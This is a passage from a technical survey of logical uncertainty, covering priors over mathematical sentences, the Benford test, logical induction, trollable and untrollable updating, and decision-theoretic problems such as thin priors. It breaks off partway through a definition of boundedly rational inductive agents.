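An algorithm can compute probabilities for sentences if it ignores all logical relations between them, for instance by giving each one 1/2. Mercier and colleagues reject this approach because it leaves no reason to use a logical language. They also reject restricting the language to sentences in which each "some" and "every" ranges over numbers below a stated limit. Computable priors exist for these sentences, but only because a finite calculation can check each one, so a coherent reasoner would run the calculation and have no uncertainty left.

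They hope for something in between. One suggestion is to put probabilities on impossible worlds, as Pettigrew does. Another is to require only that a reasoner who has learned both A and "A implies B" gives B probability 1. The second is very close to Garber's rule for his scientist with a small language, which let her treat the same discovery as evidence for or against a theory. Anyone using a computable prior that obeys such a rule would still need a reason to start with one set of probabilities instead of another.

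Putnam, however, demanded a rich language. Physics and statistics use real and complex numbers, geometry and measure theory, so Mercier and colleagues think a useful inductive logic may need at least second-order arithmetic, in which variables range over sets of numbers as well as numbers. They expect an interesting computable prior to be even harder to find for second-order arithmetic.

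## Priors and tests proposed by AI researchers, 2012 to 2016

Between 2012 and 2016, a small group of AI researchers proposed specific priors over mathematical sentences, and tests that a good method should pass. Most of the researchers worked at or with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies how to make highly capable AI systems reliable.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain MIRI's interest in logical uncertainty with the example of a box containing a machine that sends a ball dropped in at the top to one of two chutes. A logically omniscient observer who knew exactly how the machine was built would also know which chute the ball will come out of. An AI system would often know how something works without knowing what it will do, because it would have to predict the effects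 of plans and programs that it has no time to run. The hardest case is a system that designs a more capable successor, because if it could work out in advance everything the successor would do, the successor would not be more capable. MIRI's *New report* (2015) states that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed yet.

MIRI's researchers did not expect the first theories to be practical. Soares and Fallenstein compare these theories to Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the account makes clear what practical chess programs approximate. Several of the proposals from these years are also impossible to run.

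### Demski's random theories

In 2012, Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed building a mathematical theory at random, one sentence at a time:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely.
2. Keep it if it is consistent with the sentences kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually keeps it.

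For example, suppose the only sentences are "A", "not A", "not B" and "A implies B", and that all 24 orders of drawing them are equally likely. The process keeps "A" unless it has already drawn "not A", or both "not B" and "A implies B". "A" comes before "not A" in 12 orders, but in two of those, "not B" and "A implies B" both come before "A" and rule it out. The probability of A is therefore 10/24.

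B follows whenever the process keeps both "A" and "A implies B", although B is not itself on the list. In the ten orders where the process keeps "A", it can keep only whichever of "A implies B" and "not B" comes earlier. Each comes earlier in five of the ten orders, so the probability of B is 5/24. In the other 19 of the 24 orders, the process keeps "not B".

If the process draws infinitely many sentences, every theorem gets probability 1, because the process is bound to draw it at some point and it never contradicts a consistent collection. For any other sentence, the process eventually keeps either the sentence or its negation, so their probabilities add up to 1. For arithmetic, the collection can start with the axioms of PA. Every sentence independent of PA then gets a probability strictly between 0 and 1, because the process might draw either the sentence or its negation first.

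Demski modelled this on algorithmic probability, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. Solomonoff's prior predicts a sequence of zeros and ones by weighting every program that could print it, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. If the n-th digit recorded whether the n-th sentence is true, this prior would give some weight to sequences that mark both a sentence and its negation as true, because it takes no account of logic. Discarding inconsistent sentences prevents this.

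As with the construction by Mercier and colleagues, no algorithm can carry out all the consistency checks. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* says they would require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Demski's algorithm instead draws sentences one at a time, searches for a contradiction for a limited time after each, and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. It continues until either the sentence of interest or its negation appears, then starts again with a longer time limit. The share of runs that end with the sentence converges to its prior probability, because every contradiction has a finite proof and longer searches miss fewer contradictions. The prior is therefore limit-computable, again without an error bound.

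Demski hoped that the early guesses would also be useful. If a theorem's proof is too long to find in the time available, the approximation treats the theorem like an unprovable sentence and bases its probability on how well it fits the evidence. This is the right approach, but the starting values have little to do with mathematics. Before the search finds the factor 83, the guess for "8051 is prime" depends mostly on whether that sentence or its negation tends to appear first, which depends on their lengths rather than on how common primes are.

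### Nine sentences out of ten

Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, reports on a MIRI workshop in December 2013 that looked for properties a prior should have beyond coherence. One was that if a reasoner learns that 90 per cent of a long list of sentences are true, and knows nothing else about them, it should give each a probability of about 0.9. Paul Christiano noticed that Demski's prior lacks this property.

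Suppose a reasoner learns that exactly nine of ten unrelated sentences, F(1) to F(10), are true. If the process reaches them in order, it is equally likely to draw F(1) or its negation first, so F(1) gets a probability of 0.5. F(2) gets 0.75, F(3) gets 0.875, and the probabilities keep rising until the process has made one sentence false. Hahn's example has 10^100 sentences, of which 10^99 are false. The process in effect tosses a fair coin for each of about the first 2 × 10^99 sentences. By then it has made 10^99 of them false, so it must make all the rest true.

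This is a problem because the process tends to reach short sentences first. If the order were random, each sentence would have a 90 per cent chance of being true. Instead, F(1) gets a probability of about 0.5, and so does F(c) for any enormous number c with a short definition. Someone using this prior would expect F to be false in half of the easily described cases, even though it is true in 90 per cent of all cases.

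If someone tosses a fair coin ten times and reports exactly nine heads, each toss has a 0.9 chance of having been heads. Demski's prior does not give the corresponding probability of 0.9, because the sentence "90 per cent are true" is short. The process is far more likely to draw that sentence early than to arrive at 90 per cent by chance. Learning the sentence therefore mostly selects runs in which the process drew it first and then tossed coins.

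The workshop produced some ideas for a repair. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent probabilities that maximise a quantity like entropy, which would spread belief as evenly as the constraints allow. Hahn thought it more promising to change the statistic so that it describes a random choice from the list, weighted towards short sentences in the same way as the process. The language would then need symbols for those weights. Hahn did not consider any of these ideas a complete proposal.

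### Certainty about general laws

Demski also admitted that seeing more and more instances of a general law raises the law's probability under his prior, but not always to 1. Suppose the process produces a theory containing the law with probability 0.02, and with probability 0.01 a theory in which every numbered instance holds but some object without a number is an exception. As the reasoner confirms more instances, the probability of the law approaches only 0.02/0.03, or two thirds, because every numbered instance holds in both theories.

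Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues avoided this in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) by imposing the Gaifman condition. The theories with unnamed exceptions then have a total probability of 0, and the law's probability tends to 0.02/0.02 = 1. The paper uses higher-order logic, where variables can also range over properties and functions. Hutter and colleagues also wanted a form of non-dogmatism, with positive probability for every sentence that is true in some model where each object has a name.

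*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* proves that priors with all the properties it lists exist. One way to construct such a prior is to list all the sentences that are true in at least one model with no unnamed objects, choose such a model for each sentence, and average the models with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each model satisfies the Gaifman condition because it has no unnamed objects, and so does the weighted average.

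Over arithmetic, such probabilities match the truth exactly, so no algorithm can even approach them. In July 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that a much weaker demand already causes trouble. Their result concerns two kinds of sentence:

- A Π1 sentence has the form "every number has property F", where a finite calculation can check F for any given number. Goldbach's conjecture is an example.
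- A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that...", where a finite calculation can check the rest for any given x and y. The twin prime conjecture is an example.

MIRI's *New report* (2014) states that if a probability assignment P is coherent, is the limit of an algorithm's guesses, and gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, then P gives arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences.

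A self-referential sentence shows how this happens. Gödel's method gives a Π2 sentence S equivalent to "for every k and m, there is a stage n after m at which Pₙ(S) is below 1/k", where Pₙ(S) is the algorithm's n-th guess at the probability of S.

1. Suppose S is false. Then there are some k and m such that every guess after stage m is at least 1/k, and so P(S) is at least 1/k.
2. In that case, "every guess for S after stage m is at least 1/k" is a true Π1 sentence and has probability 1. It contradicts S, so coherence requires P(S) = 0.
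3. These two results conflict, so S must be true. The guesses therefore fall below every threshold at arbitrarily late stages. Since they converge, P(S) = 0.

The reasoner ends up certain that a true sentence is false. The theorem doesn't apply to Demski's prior, because that prior never becomes certain of some true Π1 sentences, such as "PA is consistent". The theorem doesn't establish whether a reasoner would wrongly reject the twin prime conjecture, but it does imply that any limit-computable prior either remains uncertain about some true general laws or is confidently wrong about some more complex ones.

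### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

A reasoner that predicts programs may have to predict itself. Tarski's theorem prevents a language like that of arithmetic from defining its own truth, and one might expect a similar obstacle for probability. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way around most of it. They added a symbol for P to the language and imposed a reflection principle: for all fractions a and b,

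if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

A reasoner who gives A a probability of 0.7 must be certain that her probability for A lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. She can know her own probability to any precision, but need not know its exact value.

This small gap deals with sentences like the liar, "this sentence is false". Let L be a sentence equivalent to "P(L) is less than 1/2".

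- If P(L) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of that by the reflection principle. She would then be certain of L, so P(L) would be 1.
- If P(L) were above 1/2, she would be certain of that. She would then be certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0.
- P(L) must therefore be exactly 1/2. She is certain that it lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but gives probability 1/2 to the claim that it is below 1/2.

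If she also had to know the exact value, she would be certain that P(L) = 1/2, which makes L false, and the contradiction would return.

It remains to show that such a P exists, which is difficult because the probabilities have to be right about themselves. The proof starts with any coherent P and considers all the coherent Q that are right about P, meaning that Q gives probability 1 to every true claim of the form "a < P(A) < b". There is always at least one such Q, because one can take a model in which the symbol for P stands for the actual P. Averaging two such Q gives another. Also, if P₁, P₂, ... converge to P, and Q₁, Q₂, ... are right about them and converge to Q, then Q is right about P. This is because strict inequalities that hold for P also hold for anything close enough to it, and it would fail if Q had to be right about exact values. Under these conditions, an infinite-dimensional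 version of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own collection of Q, and this P is right about itself.

A fixed-point theorem of this kind gives no method for finding P. The result is also incompatible with the Gaifman condition. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the reasoner would be certain of G, so P(G) must be 1. She is then certain that P(G) is less than 1, which is false, and also certain that it is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. The Gaifman condition would make her certain that P(G) is above every number in this sequence, but no number below 1 is.

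### The Benford test

None of these priors helps much when a reasoner needs a sensible probability before a calculation finishes. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues therefore required an algorithm to output one probability for each sentence within a time limit, and proposed a test of whether those probabilities are reasonable, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015).

The test uses a fast-growing sequence of powers of 3. The first is 3³ = 27 and the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and later ones are far larger. Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of the third number.

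Even when a power of 3 is too large for anyone to compute its leading digit, there is a sensible probability that the digit is 1. Under Benford's law, the leading digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.301 for a leading 1. This is a theorem for the powers of 3. The leading digit of 3^k depends only on the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3. These fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the leading digit is 1 when the fractional part is below log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30103. An algorithm passes the Benford test if, for a sequence of such very large powers, its probabilities for "the n-th number in the sequence starts with a 1" converge to 0.30103 as n grows.

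A programmer could pass the test by writing that figure into the program. The generalised test prevents this by requiring the right probability for every sequence of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. A sequence that alternates between true and false sentences does not qualify. Half of its sentences are true, but a trivial program can pick out the true ones, so 1/2 is a poor probability for each.

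The precise condition considers every program W that can quickly select some of the sentences. Let k be the length of W in bits, and consider the first m sentences it selects. The share of them that are true may differ from p by less than

c × k × √(log log m) ÷ √m,

where c is the same constant for all programs. With c × k = 10, this allows a difference of about 15 percentage points after 10,000 sentences and 1.6 after a million. Real coin tosses stay within such a limit with probability 1 for a large enough c. If a sequence satisfies this condition, Garrabrant and colleagues call it an irreducible pattern with probability p.

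Their algorithm assigns a probability to the N-th sentence in a list of all sentences by trying the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It compares them using pairs of short programs X and Y that both select the sentence in question:

1. Find the sentences that both X and Y select, go through them in order, and stop at the first one that the algorithm cannot prove or refute within the time limit. Calculate what share of the settled ones are true.
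2. Give the candidate value a penalty for its distance from that share. The penalty is larger when there are more settled cases and smaller when Y is long. If X is longer, in bits, than this penalty, use the length of X instead.
3. For each Y, take the X that gives the smallest penalty. Then take the Y for which that smallest penalty is largest.
4. Choose the candidate value for which the result is lowest.

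X selects a class of similar sentences, and Y selects part of that class to check whether the frequency still holds there. Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and a program Z selects exactly that pattern. If a value is close to p, using Z as X keeps the penalty below a fixed bound for every Y. If a value is far from p, using Z as Y eventually pushes the penalty above that bound, because any part of the pattern that a short X selects has a frequency near p. The algorithm's answers therefore converge to p.

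The definition of an irreducible pattern addresses which sentences count as similar. Statements that numbers near 8051 are prime do not form an irreducible pattern with probability 0.11, because a quick program can select the numbers that the four divisions do not rule out, and those are prime far more often than 11% of the time.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the algorithm passes the generalised test. It passes the original test only if the first digits in their sequence form an irreducible pattern, which they conjecture but cannot prove. The proof gives no useful guarantee at realistic sizes, because it relies on settled cases from the sequence itself, and a real computer can settle only the first two, which start with 2 and 7. In practice, a good answer would have to come from a broader class, such as all powers of 3. The algorithm also has to run every program up to a certain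 length on every earlier sentence.

The algorithm gives each sentence only one number, so a sentence can be followed over time by repeatedly putting "not not" in front of it, which produces equivalent sentences further down the list. The numbers for these sentences converge to 1 if the original sentence is provable and to 0 if it is refutable. Garrabrant and colleagues did not know whether the numbers converge when the original sentence is independent, and they asked whether any algorithm could pass the generalised test while also converging to coherent probabilities.

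### Inductive coherence

A different requirement is that a reasoner's probabilities be approximately coherent across sentences it cannot yet settle. Let Aₙ be "the digit of pi in place 10ⁿ is even" and Bₙ be "the digit of pi in place 10ⁿ is odd". For each n, exactly one of these is true, and a reasoner can know this without calculating the digit.

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues define what it means for a reasoner to respect such relations in time. They consider an algorithm that produces a guess Mₙ(A) for every sentence A at every stage n, and sequences of sentences that some program can write down quickly, reaching the n-th sentence in a time that grows no faster than some power of n. The algorithm is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

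- Its guesses for a plain contradiction converge to 0.
- If each sentence in a quick sequence provably implies the next, then Mₙ(Aₙ) converges.
- If three quick sequences are such that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is provably true for each n, then Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) converges to 1.

If Cₙ is a contradiction, the last condition gives the result for the digits of pi. The guesses for "even" and "odd" must add up to nearly 1 from some stage on, even if nobody could calculate the digits by then. If Bₙ and Cₙ are both contradictions, the guesses for any quick sequence of theorems must converge to 1, however long the proofs are. A sequence that repeats one sentence forever also counts as quick, so the conditions imply that the guesses for each sentence converge and that their limits are coherent.

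Changing one part of Demski's prior leads to an algorithm that does all this. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior* describes the change, which Garrabrant, Fallenstein and Demski had developed earlier. The modified process draws random programs instead of random sentences, and adds all the sentences that a program prints if they are consistent with the collection. This helps because Demski's original process is unlikely to draw any particular long sentence, even one that follows a simple pattern. A short program can print all the sentences in the pattern, and the modified process will probably draw that program early.

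At stage n, the approximation runs 2ⁿ random programs for 2ⁿ steps each and looks for contradictions using proofs of length up to 2ⁿ. Its guess for a sentence is the exact share of all possible random inputs for which that sentence ends up in the collection. At stage 10, there are already 2^1,048,576 possible inputs. The theorem limits only the stage by which the guesses reflect a pattern, not the time needed to reach that stage.

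Inductive coherence does not determine how to divide the probability between "even" and "odd", so a reasoner could give 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other for every n. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their framework gives no reason to expect a probability of 10 per cent for the claim that digit 10^100 of pi is a 7. The Benford algorithm is designed for such frequencies, but nobody had shown that it respects logical relations in general. In 2016, *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that MIRI's researchers had achieved each property separately but found it "difficult to get both at once". Later that year, the logical induction criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues combined the two.

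### Estimators that are best on average

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel took a different approach in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), using complexity theory instead of formal logic. Their starting point is a quantity f(x) that may be hard to calculate, such as 1 if x has some property and 0 if it does not, together with a probability distribution over questions x for each size k. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

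average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + a gap that becomes negligible as k grows.

An example is the claim "the smaller prime factor of x ends in 3", where x is the product of two random primes with k digits each. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for factoring such numbers on an ordinary computer. If no polynomial-time method does better than chance on this claim, the best estimate of its probability is about 1/4, since large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often.

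An optimal estimator is calibrated on every class of questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can recognise. Suppose its estimates on such a class, making up a fixed share of all questions, were too high by 0.1 on average. Subtracting 0.1 from each would reduce the average squared error on that class by 0.01, so the estimator would not have been optimal. Optimal estimates also approximately respect logical relations. If exactly one of two claims is true for each x, the estimates for the two add up to nearly 1 on average.

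Kosoy and Appel's main existence result is that every bounded f has an optimal estimator for any given distributions, provided that the estimator can use a short string of advice for each size and that the gap need only be negligible in a suitably averaged sense. The smallest achievable error never rises as the time limit increases and cannot fall below 0, so it cannot keep falling by a fixed amount every time the limit goes up. At most sizes, there is therefore a limit beyond which extra polynomial time hardly helps, and the advice identifies a good program for that limit. The estimator doesn't need advice when someone can quickly generate random questions together with their answers, because it can then test programs on these examples. This is possible for the factoring question, since one can choose two primes first and then multiply them.

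Unlike the priors on sentences, this definition gives a clear meaning to "the best estimate available with limited computation". But it depends on a distribution over questions, and a single sentence does not come with one. MacFie's average accuracy has the same problem. Polynomial time also allows too much computation to explain the estimate of 0.49 after four divisions. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test for primes in 2002, so an optimal estimator can return 0 or 1 for every number.

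### Which requirements each proposal met

The table compares the six proposals by the requirements that their authors and MIRI's other researchers had set.

| Proposal | What an algorithm can do | Requirements met | Requirements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski: random theories | Approach the probabilities in the limit | Coherence; no consistent sentence gets 0 | Using a known frequency such as 90 per cent; certainty about a law from its instances |
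| Hutter and colleagues: Gaifman priors | Not even approach them, over arithmetic | Coherence; certainty about a law from its instances | Computability, even in the limit |
| Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász: reflection | Not compute them; the proof gives no way to approach them | Coherence; accurate beliefs about one's own probabilities | Computability; the Gaifman condition |
| Garrabrant and colleagues: Benford algorithm | Compute one probability per sentence, very slowly | Learning frequencies | Proven convergence to coherent probabilities |
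| Garrabrant and colleagues: inductive coherence | Compute a guess at each stage, with no error bound | Coherence in the limit; respecting logical relations before finding proofs | Learning frequencies |
| Kosoy and Appel: optimal estimators | Compute estimates in polynomial time, in general with advice | Best average accuracy; calibration | A probability for a single sentence without a chosen distribution |

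## What logical induction left unsolved, 2016 to 2026

In "Logical Induction", Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a ticket on each sentence, which pays $1 if the sentence is true, while a separate process lists more and more theorems. A trading strategy is a program that looks at the prices and decides which tickets to buy or sell. It is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some power of n. Its profit or loss on a given day depends on which sentences are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider every case that the theorems listed so far do not rule out.

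The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy with bounded losses can make unlimited profit from its prices. Suppose, for example, that it went on charging 20 cents for tickets saying that later and later digits of pi are 7s. If only about one ticket in ten wins, a strategy could keep selling them and profit without limit, so a logical inductor cannot make this mistake forever. Nor can its prices for "this digit is even" and "this digit is odd" go on adding up to $1.10, because a strategy could sell both tickets each time.

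Unlimited profit would take infinitely many days to accumulate, so the definition constrains the whole infinite sequence of prices but doesn't determine the prices on any particular day.

### Prices on a particular day

Garrabrant and colleagues built an algorithm that meets the definition but did not work out its running time, which depends on the order in which the algorithm lists trading strategies and fractions. It is certainly slow, because each day it combines the trades of many strategies and then tries lists of prices until it finds one at which the combined trade can gain very little, whichever sentences turn out to be true. For 20 sentences priced in whole cents, there are about 10^40 lists to try, and about a million combinations of true and false to check for each.

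As with other limit-computable probabilities, no algorithm can tell the user how close a price is to its limit, and this is so even for theorems alone. Suppose an algorithm could give a deadline for any sentence and any margin, such that if the sentence is a theorem, its price stays within that margin of $1 after the deadline. Then one could find out whether any sentence is a theorem:

1. Search for a proof of the sentence. At the same time, check whether its price ever misses a deadline, for margins of 1 cent, 0.1 cents, 0.01 cents and so on.
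2. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof and the price never misses a deadline.
3. If it is not a theorem, a logical inductor's price for it converges to less than $1, so the price eventually misses one.

No algorithm can identify theorems in this way, so none can supply the deadlines. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that more computation per day would make convergence faster, but they leave how much faster as an open problem.

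"Logical Induction" proves that if a logical inductor's prices are changed in any way on finitely many days, it is still a logical inductor. The paper's example sets every price to 0 on the 23rd day. The result holds because a trading strategy can make only a limited profit from finitely many bad days, and afterwards it faces the original inductor's prices. A logical inductor could therefore spend its first 10^100 days charging $1 for "8051 is prime" and $1 for "8051 is not prime", even though dividing 8051 by 83 shows that it is not prime. This also means that nobody can tell from a finite record of prices whether a reasoner is a logical inductor.

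Satisfying the definition therefore doesn't guarantee that today's beliefs are reasonable. The algorithm in the paper does better than the definition requires, but not by enough to solve this. Its construction implies that if strategy number k on its list can lose at most b dollars, it can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With $1 to lose, the limit is $12 for the first strategy and about 6 × 10^301 dollars for strategy number 1,000, so a mistake that only strategies that far down the list exploit could persist for longer than anyone could wait.

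The definition also excludes some prices that look ideal. A logical inductor's prices converge to coherent probabilities, but a market that quoted those final probabilities from the first day would not satisfy the definition. Roughly, a strategy could read the fixed prices for an endless series of coin tosses, follow the sequence of results that the prices make least likely, and buy ever cheaper tickets on it. It would spend less than a fixed sum in total, and no proof would ever rule out that all its tickets win. This exclusion is odd, but it is less troubling than allowing absurd prices for 10^100 days, because no algorithm could quote those final probabilities anyway.

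Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that their criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning". They compare the algorithm to Solomonoff's prior, which nobody can run but which resembles practical methods that combine many predictors and reward the accurate ones. They suggest trying something similar with logical induction, using fast strategies in a narrow field and standard optimisation to find roughly stable prices, but they had not tested this. They also list things the algorithm cannot do, such as concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture when asked. It also offers only a weak answer to the problem of old evidence, because it finds new patterns in old data by going through every possible strategy, and Einstein did not find general relativity that way.

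Independent sentences raise a different difficulty, because a ticket on one never pays out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers letting the owner exchange the ticket on day t for one on a version of the sentence that mentions only numbers up to t, and proves that no simple rule of this kind works. For example, the sentence "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but its version for day t is always true, because t is the largest number up to t. The owner of a ticket on this false sentence could therefore collect $1 on any day.

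One could instead assign probabilities only to sentences that a known computation will settle, such as claims about digits of pi. This would exclude the twin prime conjecture, but the argument against deadlines would no longer apply, since it relies on sentences that may have no proof.

### Proofs in a misleading order

A logical inductor changes its prices in response to strategies' trades, rather than by applying Bayes' theorem to each new proof. A simpler approach would be to start with a computable prior and update it on each new theorem. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that this approach can fail badly.

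Suppose that an algorithm calculates a mathematician's probabilities, that they respect truth tables, and that she gives no theorem probability 0. Let A be a sentence about which she is unsure. Somebody who shows her nothing but true theorems can lower her probability for A as far as they like. The proof develops an idea of Scott Garrabrant's:

1. Find a theorem t such that P(t given A) is at most 1/2. There always is one. As in the proof that no algorithm can estimate coherent probabilities, a program can consult her probabilities and then print whatever she thinks at most 50 per cent likely given A.
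2. Because t is a theorem, "A implies t" is a theorem too. Show her that one.
3. She now rules out every case in which A is true and t is false. These cases held at least half of A's probability. She rules out no case in which A is false, so the odds on A fall by at least half.
4. Her new probabilities still meet the original assumptions, so there is another such theorem to show her.

If the probability of A starts at 0.5, one theorem lowers it to 1/3 or less, and ten lower it below 0.001. Theorems of the form "not A implies t" raise it in the same way, so a troll can then raise it above 0.999, lower it again, and repeat this forever. Updating on the fact that t has a proof, instead of on t itself, does not prevent this.

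The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski suggests that learning of this theorem may reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. Each such update resembles sensible reasoning, but a long run of them in the same direction causes trouble.

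Demski worries less about malicious colleagues than about mathematicians misleading themselves by choosing which proofs to look for. The theorem also applies to sentences that someone will eventually prove, so a reasoner could be almost certain that a statement is false until it is proved. Someone in a discussion at MIRI suggested that the problem comes from ignoring how the evidence was selected. For example, a visitor to a ball pit should draw different conclusions from ten red balls picked at random than from ten picked by someone who wanted to show her red ones.

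Sam Eisenstat found a prior that takes this into account, which Demski describes in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). Like Demski's 2012 prior, it draws sentences at random and discards any that contradict earlier ones. Unlike that prior, it checks for contradictions only with truth tables, which an algorithm can always do, so its probabilities are computable. It also treats the order of the draws as the order in which the reasoner learns facts. If the fifth fact the reasoner learns is a proved theorem, it updates on "the fifth sentence drawn was this theorem", not merely on "this theorem is true".

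A small example shows the effect. Suppose that only A, "not A", t and "not t" remain to be drawn, all equally likely. A has probability 1/2, since it comes before "not A" in half of all orders. Now someone announces "A implies t". Drawing "not t" would now rule out A as well, so there are four possibilities for the next draw:

- A comes next, with probability 1/4, and is true.
- "Not A" or "not t" comes next, with probability 1/2, and A is false.
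- t comes next, with probability 1/4, and A then has an even chance.

The new probability of A is 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, whereas the trollable mathematician's would have fallen to 1/3. The difference grows with repetition. After ten such announcements about ten different theorems, again with equal weights, the probability of A is about 0.09, compared with less than 0.001 for the trollable mathematician.

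As long as the announcements do not settle A by truth tables, A could be the next sentence drawn, so its probability cannot fall below the fixed chance of drawing A. Likewise, the chance of drawing "not A" keeps the probability of A away from 1. Demski also proves that the probabilities converge, and that the limit depends on which sentences are eventually announced but not on their order. If every theorem of PA is announced, the limit is coherent.

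This protects Bayesian updating from trolling but provides little mathematical judgement, since the starting probabilities have as little to do with mathematics as those of Demski's prior. A logical inductor also resists trolling, because otherwise a trading strategy could profit from the endless swings in its probabilities by buying low and selling high. In *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, also from 2018, Demski still called logical induction the "gold standard" for logical uncertainty, though he hoped that simple random processes like Eisenstat's would gain more of its properties.

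### What would follow from a falsehood

Mathematicians often ask what would be true if some conjecture were false. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Fermat's last theorem. A mathematician who was asked in 1993 what would follow from its failure would have talked about certain unusual elliptic curves. Once the theorem was proved, any statement could be derived from its failure, including 1 = 2, but the earlier answer is more useful.

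A computer program that makes decisions needs to work out what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. The program's choice is a mathematical fact about its code. To compare two options, it has to consider what would happen if it chose each of them, and at least one of these assumptions is false.

The natural approach is to use conditional probabilities, dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of A. A logical inductor's early prices can make this ratio nonsensical. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a day on which "A and B" costs 12 cents and A costs 1 cent, which would give B a probability of 1,200 per cent, so their definition caps the result at 1. They prove that conditioning a logical inductor on A produces a logical inductor for the original axioms plus A. But if the axioms refute A, the enlarged set is contradictory. No possible case then remains in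 which a strategy could profit, so any prices satisfy the logical induction criterion.

The market cannot correct such errors. A trader who thinks the price of "A and B" is too low relative to that of A can buy tickets on "A and B" and sell a matching amount of tickets on A. If A turns out to be false, both kinds of ticket become worthless, and the trader never finds out who was right about B. An agent that wrongly expects an option to go badly will avoid it, so the claim that it takes the option will be false every time, and the mistake can last. Making the agent sometimes act at random would solve this, but Oesterheld and colleagues are unwilling to require rational agents to randomize.

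### A digit of pi, before and after

Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* describes a conflict that remains even if an agent can answer all such questions. Suppose someone who can reliably predict the agent's actions makes it an offer that depends on a distant digit of pi. If the digit is odd, she will ask the agent for $100. If it is even, she will give the agent $1,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her if the digit had been odd.

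Before anyone computes the digit, it has a probability of 1/2 of being odd and 1/2 of being even. An agent disposed to pay expects to gain 1/2 × $1,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $450, while an agent not disposed to pay expects to gain nothing. Then the agent computes the digit and finds that it is odd. Paying now costs $100 and brings no benefit, so an agent that acts on its new beliefs refuses. If it had foreseen this before computing the digit, it would have wanted to commit itself to paying.

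The earlier agent has a reason to prevent its successor from refusing, even though refusing may seem right because the digit was never going to be even. Benson-Tilsen describes the difference between the two as a change of goals. While ignorant, the agent has to give weight to cases in which the digit is even, and it stops doing so once it learns that the digit is odd.

If a coin replaces the digit, a known solution is for the agent to choose a complete plan in advance, using fixed probabilities that it never updates, and then follow the plan whatever it observes. For the digit, it is unclear which probabilities to fix. A logical inductor's early prices may be too crude to predict what different plans would lead to. Its later prices already reflect the answer, because some trading strategy has computed the digit by then. Those prices can't be used to find what the market's probabilities would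 have been if the computation had come out the other way.

Benson-Tilsen calls the missing object a thin prior. An algorithm should be able to calculate it ever more precisely without the calculation adding new mathematical facts to it. The prior should still contain enough information about the consequences of different plans for an agent to choose between them, and it should allow the agent to use the results of later computations when the agent deliberately conditions on them. A fixed set of beliefs used only to choose which computations to run next would be stable, but it would reveal little about what the agent will eventually do. Benson-Tilsen allows that a good thin prior might depend partly on human judgement, in which case mathematics alone could not identify it.

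A comment on his post raises another worry about the hidden computations. Some strategies might model how the agent will react to prices, and make bad predictions that steer it towards a particular action. The prices could then be untrustworthy even on matters the agent has had plenty of time to work out.

### Agents that test advice

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid conditional probabilities. Their theory of bounded inductive rationality concerns an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, the agent chooses an option, estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given, and the theory does not assume there is a fact about this.

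The agent considers a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis is a program that, for each decision, recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
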